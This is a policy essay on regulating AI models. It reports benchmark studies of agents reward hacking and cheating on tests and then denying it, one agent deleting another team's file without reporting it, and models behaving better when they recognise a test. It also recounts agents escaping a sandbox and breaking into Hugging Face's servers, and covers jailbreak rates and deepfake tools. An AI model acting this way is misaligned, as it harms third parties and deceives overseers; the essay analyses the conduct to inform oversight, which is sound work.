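Whether duties on the model are worth this effort depends partly on whether models differ in ways that matter for safety. They differ enormously in how often they cheat. Agents sometimes reach a goal by exploiting a loophole in how someone scores or checks the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents do this across 25 scenarios and has results for 20 models.

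*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. In the results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. The four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

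The small differences may be due to chance, since the likely range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. An error of that size could not explain a gap between 4% and 63%. The scenarios tempt agents to cheat, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower, but two firms whose coding assistants have the same interface could still expose their customers to very different risks. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and also sells private tests to developers.

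The developer's name is a poor guide to how a model will behave. Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5 cheated about three times as often as Opus 5.5. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in web pages and files. A law therefore can't rely on a single answer to whether a model is "safe".

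Training partly explains why some models exploit loopholes more often than others. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for results, and a badly designed task can reward the wrong ones. NIST warns that developers have run into reward hacking as they use this method more for coding and other complex work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its V3 model through reinforcement learning, exploits loopholes much more often than V3 on the same tasks. Only the developer can fix badly designed training tasks, which is a strong argument for placing a duty on the developer.

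### What instructions and surroundings change

Some bad behaviour can be reduced without changing a model's weights. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol did worse than the previous model in two tests of candour. They more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. A firm that uses either model through the API doesn't get this benefit unless it writes similar instructions itself. A regulator could therefore correctly find worse behaviour when testing the model alone than when testing it in Codex.

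Instructions are less reliable against determined cheating. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models tried 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, for example by searching the web for a published solution. The models appeared to solve 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A list of forbidden methods and a warning that cheating meant failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated, and four cheated more under one of the stricter prompts. The instructions also shifted some of the remaining cheating from web searches to probing the test's own computers.

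Seeing other agents cheat can also lead a model to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in all. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. On a new problem with no record of other agents' work, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

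A model could pass a test that runs one agent at a time but cheat constantly in a team of fifty. The developer can't foresee every team, but the company that assembles one can keep rejected work out of the shared record so that other agents never see it. A small firm can take this system-level measure without changing the model's weights.

Gray Swan tested different models on the same scenarios, while Vaid varied what the agents saw. Both changes made a large difference. A duty on the developer to reduce cheating and a duty on the agent's operator to control its surroundings would each cover something the other misses.

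### When a model recognises a test

Test results are useful only if a model behaves the same way after release. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models could distinguish tests from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as the more likely test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Much stronger models have appeared since, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

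There is evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that such thoughts made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model believes nobody is testing it.

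Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 5% of the remaining 20%, so testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

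Rare failures are hard to rule out even if the model never recognises a test. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs without one. A service with 100 million conversations a day could meet that standard and still have up to 10,000 failures daily. Developers therefore also need evidence from real use, and when another firm runs the app, that firm may hold much of that evidence.

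Cheating causes the opposite error. It made Kouremetis's models look more capable at hacking than they were, with some scores up to five times too high. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it examined cheated on cyber tasks, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Evaluators evidently cannot rely on asking a model how it got its answer and need to read the record of what it did.

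METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published an unusually detailed outside review of Anthropic's safety case on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

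That reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve, even if nothing goes wrong with the training. The review also shows the value of access. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version, which is all that most people will get under California's SB 53, would have formed too favourable a view. SB 53 does not require developers to give any outsider the kind of access METR had.

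### Whether safety is a property of the model

Some critics think that testing and training models is mostly the wrong approach, however well developers do it. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the best-known version of this argument, which can be set out in five steps.

1. Whether an answer is harmful often depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model usually can't see what that will be, and an attacker can hide it.
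3. The model must therefore help both the honest and the dishonest user who send the same request, or refuse both.
4. For general skills such as writing emails, refusing both would cost far too much.
5. The main defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model.

Their chief example is phishing. A phishing email may tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open a link. The text is an ordinary work email, and the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. To prevent phishing emails, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails. Scanners that check incoming mail and lists of dangerous web addresses are much better defences, and they work equally well when a human wrote the message.

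The argument is convincing for this kind of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected developers to find it easier to judge an account with hundreds of requests than a single request, and Anthropic detected the 2025 spying campaign this way.

But agents make the second step less secure. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign writes the email, builds the fake login page and stores the stolen passwords, so the model handles the harmful part too. Training it to stop there would not prevent anyone from using it for ordinary emails. Attackers can still split up the work or lie about its purpose, as the spies did, but this takes effort and loses them some of the benefits of automation.

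The fourth step depends on the skill involved. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions, because most of a bioterrorist's work involves general biology. They add that information about pathogens is already on the internet and that the hard part is the laboratory work. This argument was easier to defend in 2024, when models did little more than answer questions. Today's models can work on a research problem for hours and could help with the later stages too. A developer can make such misuse harder by refusing only a narrow band of dangerous requests and exempting vetted scientists.

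These refusals work most of the time. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons got past the safeguards 2.9% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 77% chance of at least one success against Astra. But many attempts would fail for the same reason, though Faisal reports that the safeguards do weaken under sustained pressure. Training a model to refuse gives the developer time to notice the attempts and close the account, but it is a poor defence on its own.

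Narayanan and Kapoor exempt from their argument material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. The agent that deleted another team's file belongs to this second group. Nobody was trying to misuse it, the harm was visible in the agent's own record, and the choice of model changed how often such incidents happened.

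Safety is therefore sometimes a model property, as the moderate reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay holds. Some measures work best in the weights and others in the system or its setting, so lawmakers have to decide where to act on each hazard. The essay's title is too sweeping for agents, but its advice on testing is still sound. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a developer has little incentive to find out how much its model could help a skilled attacker if it couldn't fix the problem afterwards, and they want independent testers to lead that work. This supports the EU's requirement for outside evaluators, which is a duty on the model.

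### Regulating use instead of development

A related argument is that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate models. Perault (2025) makes this argument for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Lawmakers didn't regulate TCP/IP, the protocol that carries internet traffic, but held people responsible for what they did online. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers but has no special rules for making hammers. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal, with or without AI. In Perault's view, rules on development add costs that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, without making criminals easier to convict. Writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2026, deVadoss also argued for regulating use.

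The firm invests in AI start-ups and would gain if they faced fewer rules, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong. Perault's point about existing law is sound when a fraudster has a chatbot write letters. Prosecutors need training and money for such cases more than a new statute.

His concern about start-ups applies less to the laws passed since. SB 53 reserves most of its duties for large developers, and the compute thresholds exclude nearly all small companies. Regulating only use could even hurt start-ups. If the firm that runs an agent is liable for everything the agent does, a small company that rents a model pays for faults that it can't fix by training and may not know about. Public test results would help it choose a better model, and one way to get them is to require developers to test their models and publish the results.

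The hammer comparison is weakest for agents because, unlike a hammer, an agent can choose what it does. In August 2026 a UK safety evaluation found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). No user had set out to break the law. A court could still hold the company that ran the agent liable for carelessness, but it would first have to decide what testing and safeguards were reasonable. Duties on the model are meant to settle that in advance.

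Stoica (2026) makes a stronger version of the case in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-founded the AI companies Arena, Databricks and Anyscale, writes that every adult is capable of a crime and that the law responds to what people do. Nobody can test an agent before release in every setting or with tools that don't exist yet. He would keep testing as a baseline but centre the rules on continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in use, and would protect companies that report problems in good faith and fix them quickly.

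Vaid's results support Stoica's case for continuous assessment, since an agent's conduct changed drastically depending on what its teammates had done. Continuous assessment would also give a model less opportunity to behave well only when it recognises a test. But it doesn't really replace duties on the model. The EU's code already requires developers to keep monitoring a model after release, and Stoica's own comparison is with driving and medicine, where people must qualify before they start.

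Assessing a model in use also comes too late for some harms. If an agent flatters customers or occasionally deletes a file, a regulator can observe the problem and order the developer to retrain the model. But a developer can't recover weights that a thief has copied, and retraining a model that has helped someone release a pathogen won't undo the damage. For these risks, the developer has to test the model and build defences before anything goes wrong.

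## Open weights and other routes around a regulated service

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's filters, age checks or logs. Open weights are one of several ways around a regulated service, and duties on that service protect only the people who use it.

### Where a refused user can go

Suppose a law requires a developer's chat app to refuse a certain kind of request, and the app does so reliably. Someone who still wants the answer may first try another of the developer's products. A large developer runs a phone app, a website, an API and features inside other services, and it may add a safeguard to one of these weeks before the others.

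Small apps built on the developer's API are another route. The model's trained refusals usually still work there, and the developer can cut off an app that breaks its terms. But the firm behind the app may ignore its own legal duties, and a regulator with a few dozen staff is unlikely to notice a chatbot with 2,000 users.

Foreign services are harder to control. Even where the EU's AI Act covers them, a fine has little effect on an anonymous firm with no office or bank account in the EU. China's measures on emotional interaction services probably don't cover offshore providers. A government can order a website blocked, but this mainly stops people who don't know how to get around the block.

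Downloaded weights give the user the most control. The model still has the refusals its developer trained into it, but people can remove them, often cheaply and with little loss of ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind closed ones on average, and in December 2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, are still only some months behind. A safeguard that exists only in the leading closed models therefore keeps a new ability from a determined person only for months.

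### How much harm a rule prevents

The share of harm that a rule prevents is roughly

c × e × (1 − d)

where c is the share of harmful use that happens in the channels the rule covers, e is the share of that use the rule blocks, and d is the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere. As an illustration with invented numbers, let c be 0.8 and e be 0.9.

If nobody moves: 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 72%

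If 70% of blocked attempts succeed elsewhere: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 21.6%

In the second case, better blocking achieves little. Raising e from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the share prevented only to 23.8%. Making the alternatives slower or harder to find, so that d falls from 0.7 to 0.5, would increase it to 36%.

The value of d depends mostly on what the user wants. A lonely teenager whose AI companion flatters them didn't go looking for flattery, and if the app stops flattering them, they have little reason to install another. If d is 0.05 for such users, the rule prevents about 68% of the harm. Someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague knows what the chatbot refused and can search for a tool that will make it. If d is 0.95 for these users, the rule prevents less than 4%. A teenager attached to a virtual boyfriend is probably somewhere in between.

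The formula counts every harmful use equally, which is reasonable for scams or insults. It is a poor guide for biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic. It is also hard to apply, because an operator can measure e on its own service but can't see what happens to the people it turns away.

One such move was partly visible in 2025, however. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that recreate real people after pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted almost 35,000 such models on the two sites, most of them on Civitai. Of these models, 96% targeted women, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

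If the two counts are comparable, about one model in seven reappeared. That doesn't make d one in seven, because a single copy can serve thousands of users and every earlier download still works.

### Grok in early 2026

Around New Year, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that they made large numbers of sexualised images without consent, some of them showing children. Grok belongs to xAI, which also owned X and offered Grok as a separate app and website.

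The company restricted these products at different times. On 9 January it limited image requests in replies on X to paying subscribers, while the separate app still made images for free. On 14 January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. Guardian reporters then found that the separate app still turned photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis. The reporters could post these videos on X, where other users would still see them.

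The restrictions made a difference for people who asked Grok on impulse while scrolling through X. But anyone willing to open a second app from the same company could continue, so d was close to 1 for those users.

Regulators responded within days, though the scope of their laws limited some of them. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, but later said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings over Grok's use on X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A regulator could therefore investigate one of a company's products but not another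 with the same fault.

### What the EU has banned

The scandal helped produce a new prohibition. A coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament pushed for it, and the Parliament's centre-right and centre-left agreed on it in March, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The prohibition has applied since 2 December.

The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that create realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that create child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for purposes such as police work and safety testing. Retouching an existing intimate picture is allowed if it doesn't expose more of the body or change the nature of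 the sexual activity.

A provider breaks the rule by offering a system intended for this purpose, such as an app that advertises undressing. It also breaks the rule by offering a general tool, such as Grok, if the forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", needs no significant technical modification, and the tool lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The rule would therefore cover a tool that undresses people whenever someone asks, but not one that produced a single freak result.

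The ban applies to the system, so the provider can choose where to put its safeguards. The examples in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and pictures, and giving the public ways to report abuse. Under the recitals, providers may still develop the ability to generate such images. A model that can draw a naked body is therefore legal, but an app that lets anyone use that ability on a stranger's photograph is not.

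This wording corrects the main weakness the Grok case exposed by applying the same test to a chatbot on a social network and to a separate app. The recitals also give the Commission's AI Office authority over systems inside very large platforms and over systems whose provider belongs to the same group as the model's developer. Grok meets both descriptions, so one regulator could deal with all its versions. National authorities remain responsible for most small undressing apps. Köver reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI Act work.

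The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. That is more than twice the maximum for failing to disclose that a chatbot is an AI.

The AI Act probably does not prohibit private individuals from using such tools, although Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that they may no longer do so. The ban on use binds deployers, and the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. One example of exempt use in the European Commission's transparency guidelines is an individual who makes deep fakes and spreads them on social media. A pupil at home who uses a tool to undress a classmate in a photograph may well be committing a crime under national law, but the AI Act is aimed at whoever supplied the tool.

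### The exemption for open source

The AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and share them. Paragraph 23 of the Commission's guidelines lists three exceptions: prohibited systems, high-risk systems and those with transparency duties under Article 50. An open-source chatbot must therefore still tell people it is an AI, and undressing apps are illegal whether they are open-source or commercial.

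According to paragraph 24, someone who publishes only a model, a dataset or a software tool has no duties under Article 50, because none of these is a complete system.

The distinction between systems and components makes sense for disclosure, since people don't interact directly with a file of weights, but it is harder to apply to the new ban. Alexandersson points out that distributing weights alone is not obviously covered, even though the open-source exemption doesn't apply to prohibited systems. The ban covers systems, and under recital 97 a model alone is not a system. A developer could therefore argue that the weights of a model that generates fake nude images of real people are outside the ban until somebody builds a tool around them.

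AlgorithmWatch (2026), a digital rights group, argued before the law passed that open-source providers who take suitable precautions should not be liable when other people misuse their systems. Köver explains the concern that making developers answer for every conceivable misuse would harm open research and benefit the largest companies. The final law partly addresses this concern. Whether a provider must fix a safeguard that users have bypassed depends partly on how it released the system, since nobody can update other people's copies. According to Köver, someone who deliberately alters an open model, for instance by removing its protections, is responsible for the result as if it were a new system.

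That is a fair division of responsibility, but it depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Training a model on new pictures surely qualifies. It is less clear whether adding a ready-made file that someone else has trained does, since this takes only a few clicks but may have the same effect. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January, and it would be useful to include this example in the final version.

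### Most people use open models through someone's website

Running an image model at home requires a suitable computer and some patience, so many people use open models on a website that runs them. Hugging Face offers this through Spaces, small apps that people use in a browser. AI Forensics (2026), a European non-profit, reports that Hugging Face hosted 1.5 million Spaces and over 2.9 million models in July 2026.

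AI Forensics tested the most popular image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, and seven of the top nine removed a woman's clothes when asked in plain words. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, although Köver mentions that researchers have found ways around those refusals. In a wider review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking the pictures they produced and none checked the requests, according to a July 2026 letter to Hugging Face's chief executive from Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

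The researchers also set up Spaces of their own to see what people would ask for. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of the requests were sexual, and that 83% of those were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person. Some of the requests targeted minors. The figures show that users refused elsewhere had an easy alternative, but they don't describe image editing in general, because people looking for such tools may have found these Spaces more often than ordinary users did.

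Stan's article argues that a ban on apps misses these tools because they are further upstream. That is true of the weights but not of a Hugging Face Space, which has a page where users upload a picture and receive the result. This makes a Space a system with an interface, so its provider should be within the ban. But the provider may be an anonymous hobbyist, who could argue that a free upload isn't the commercial activity the Act requires for placing a system on the market. Hugging Face could prevent far more harm by running one filter across all Spaces. People could still download the weights, but that takes more skill and effort than opening a web page, and many who act on impulse would give up.

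### App stores, hosts and search engines as checkpoints

China already uses app stores as a checkpoint for emotional interaction services. Latham & Watkins explain that a store must check an app's safety assessment before listing it and must act if it later discovers a violation, for example by issuing a warning or removing the app. There are far fewer app stores than apps, so a regulator can supervise them closely. A store can also refuse a foreign app whose developer the regulator could never fine. But the check doesn't cover websites or weights that people run on their own computers.

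The EU's ban contains no such duty for app stores. The Commission has instead used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop undressing apps from spreading. App stores are often the main route to such apps, so this is a sensible place to start. But the list doesn't include Hugging Face or the small sites that specialise in fake nudes.

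In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members depicted in such material or associated with it, 46 of them women. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For 22 members, a page with their biography or portrait linked directly to a tool for making more such material.

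Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law for placing its strongest duties on the largest platforms when most of this harm is on small, often offshore sites. They want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve, and search engines to drop every result from seized domains. The Civitai case suggests that pressure from payment companies can be effective, since it changed the site's rules. It also shows that such pressure isn't sufficient, because the models moved to a site where people could share them for free.

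The UK has created new criminal offences of making or supplying tools that generate purported intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) advises the police on them. An offence of this kind can apply to someone who publishes a tool in any format, including a modified model. It will deter people in Britain much more than an anonymous programmer abroad.

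### Before the weights are public, and after

A developer has most of its options before it publishes a model. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to recover later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and their other abilities did not suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

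Open weights also need different pre-release tests. Testing whether the model refuses is of limited value if a user can remove the refusals, so the developer should test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach the level the company classes as high risk. A developer that gets a worse result can keep the weights private and offer the model through an API, where it can still watch for misuse and close accounts.

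EU law partly reflects this difference. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the duties to test and mitigate apply in full. But the compute threshold for systemic risk is far too high to capture the image models that people use to make fake nudes, so those models can fall outside Article 55 even though the images can ruin someone's life.

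After release, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the old behaviour will keep the old file. An order from the AI Office to withdraw the model stops new downloads from the provider's official pages but does not affect existing copies. Removal by a host can also be incomplete. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company took down only some of the offending models after journalists sent it their addresses.

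Because a release is practically irreversible, a developer should have to show that its model is safe enough before publishing the weights, at least where misuse could kill many people. The usual objection, which is often correct, is that one more release adds little danger if a similar open model is already available. Open models also benefit researchers, small firms and people who don't want to send private data to a large company. But every developer slightly ahead of the last one can make the same objection. A regulator that accepts it should compare the new model with a fixed level of dangerous ability as well as with the latest open release. Otherwise, a series of small steps could add up to a risk that nobody assessed.

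## Internal models and the reporting of incidents

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still cause harm with it before release. The models its staff use are often more capable than any the public can buy. Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that developers may also run these models with fewer safeguards, especially when measuring the limits of what a model can do. In July 2026, a test of this kind ended with a break-in at another company.

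### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, which would have masked the models' full ability, and ran the models in a sandbox without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

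Agents running on an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size that OpenAI released to the public during the incident, contributed less.

Agents stuck on a task found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. They then looked for the answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the site's servers, obtained credentials, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report.

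The attack also did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the hidden string, but some had read online that the test also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version did not check this.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its monitoring software flagged the activity and that staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the test. On 20 July they connected it with the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public.

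OpenAI had missed much earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed that the agents had internet access they should not have had. On 27 June staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders responsible for handling such incidents still did not know about the message board when cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

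### Why the interface duties did not help

None of the interface-level duties applied, mostly because they protect people who use or encounter a system, and no member of the public was using this one. The EU's disclosure duty was not yet in force, and it would have had little relevance anyway because the agents dealt almost entirely with other computers. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but another objected. If the email had been sent, the owner would have had good reason to want to know that an AI wrote it, but the AI Act's exemption for systems built solely for research might still have excused OpenAI from disclosing this.

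Rules on flattery and self-harm apply only to conversations with users, and age checks apply only when a user's age is in doubt. Identity checks for cybersecurity tools keep dangerous abilities from strangers, but here the developer gave those abilities to its own agents. However, the filters that OpenAI had turned off for its test hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attack, they refused because their filters couldn't distinguish its staff from hackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

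The EU's logging duties cover only high-risk systems and were not in force at the time of the attack. OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct the attack, so its main problem was that nobody had acted on the warnings in time.

Controls over agents would have helped, but no law required them inside the company. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it puts around ChatGPT can make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test. Its automatic reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on recordings of the incident. Another system, which monitors the reasoning that models write out, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

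A developer has a good reason to turn off refusals when testing a model's hacking ability, since a model that refuses every task reveals little about its skill. The same reason doesn't justify turning off monitoring, because a monitor that stops an agent only when it leaves the sandbox doesn't affect how well the agent does the tasks inside.

### Whether the models were on the EU market

The AI Act's duties on models generally apply once a provider has placed the model on the EU market. OpenAI never placed its research model on that market. Recital 97's exception for the most capable models might still bring the research model under the duties, but a recital only helps courts interpret the Act's articles.

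The involvement of Sol gives regulators an easier argument. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, a day after the agents got online and two days before they broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran Sol without its usual filters, but filters are part of the system, not the model, so the model was still the one on public release.

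Sol also doesn't have to be the main cause, because the Act covers incidents that a malfunction "directly or indirectly" leads to. LawAI argues that a report on Sol would then have to cover the research model too, since a report that left out the model behind most of the attack would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act requires. Some lawyers go further and argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even though the Act can't be enforced against it until launch.

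LawAI's argument is convincing for this incident, but the same break-in might have fallen outside the Act if OpenAI had tested only the research model or released Sol a week later.

### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities. Article 3(49) ties the term to AI *systems*. An incident or malfunction involving one is serious if it causes any of these results, even indirectly:

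1. a person's death or serious harm to their health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawmakers wrote this definition before they added rules on models to the Act, and never adapted it. Read literally, it probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which LawAI thinks is generally understood here to mean harm to physical objects.

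The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Paragraph 103 of its guidelines on general-purpose models includes serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's weights. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so the Commission evidently meant to cover models that act as attackers as well as models that are stolen. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to send a first report.

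This reading fits the purpose of the duty, which is to inform the AI Office when a model turns out to be dangerous. But neither the guidelines nor the code is binding, and a developer that went to court could point to the wording of Article 3(49). The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle the question, because it covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

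### California's four categories

California's SB 53 has no market condition, so internal use is no obstacle. The model does have to be above the compute threshold, however, and LawAI couldn't tell from public data whether OpenAI's research model was. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

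1. Someone gets at, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

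Under these definitions, a developer might not have to report that a foreign government had stolen the weights of the world's most capable model. In response to opponents' concerns, legislators narrowed the categories to incidents that cause actual harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena.

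The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the deception category could apply. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion in SB 53 when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

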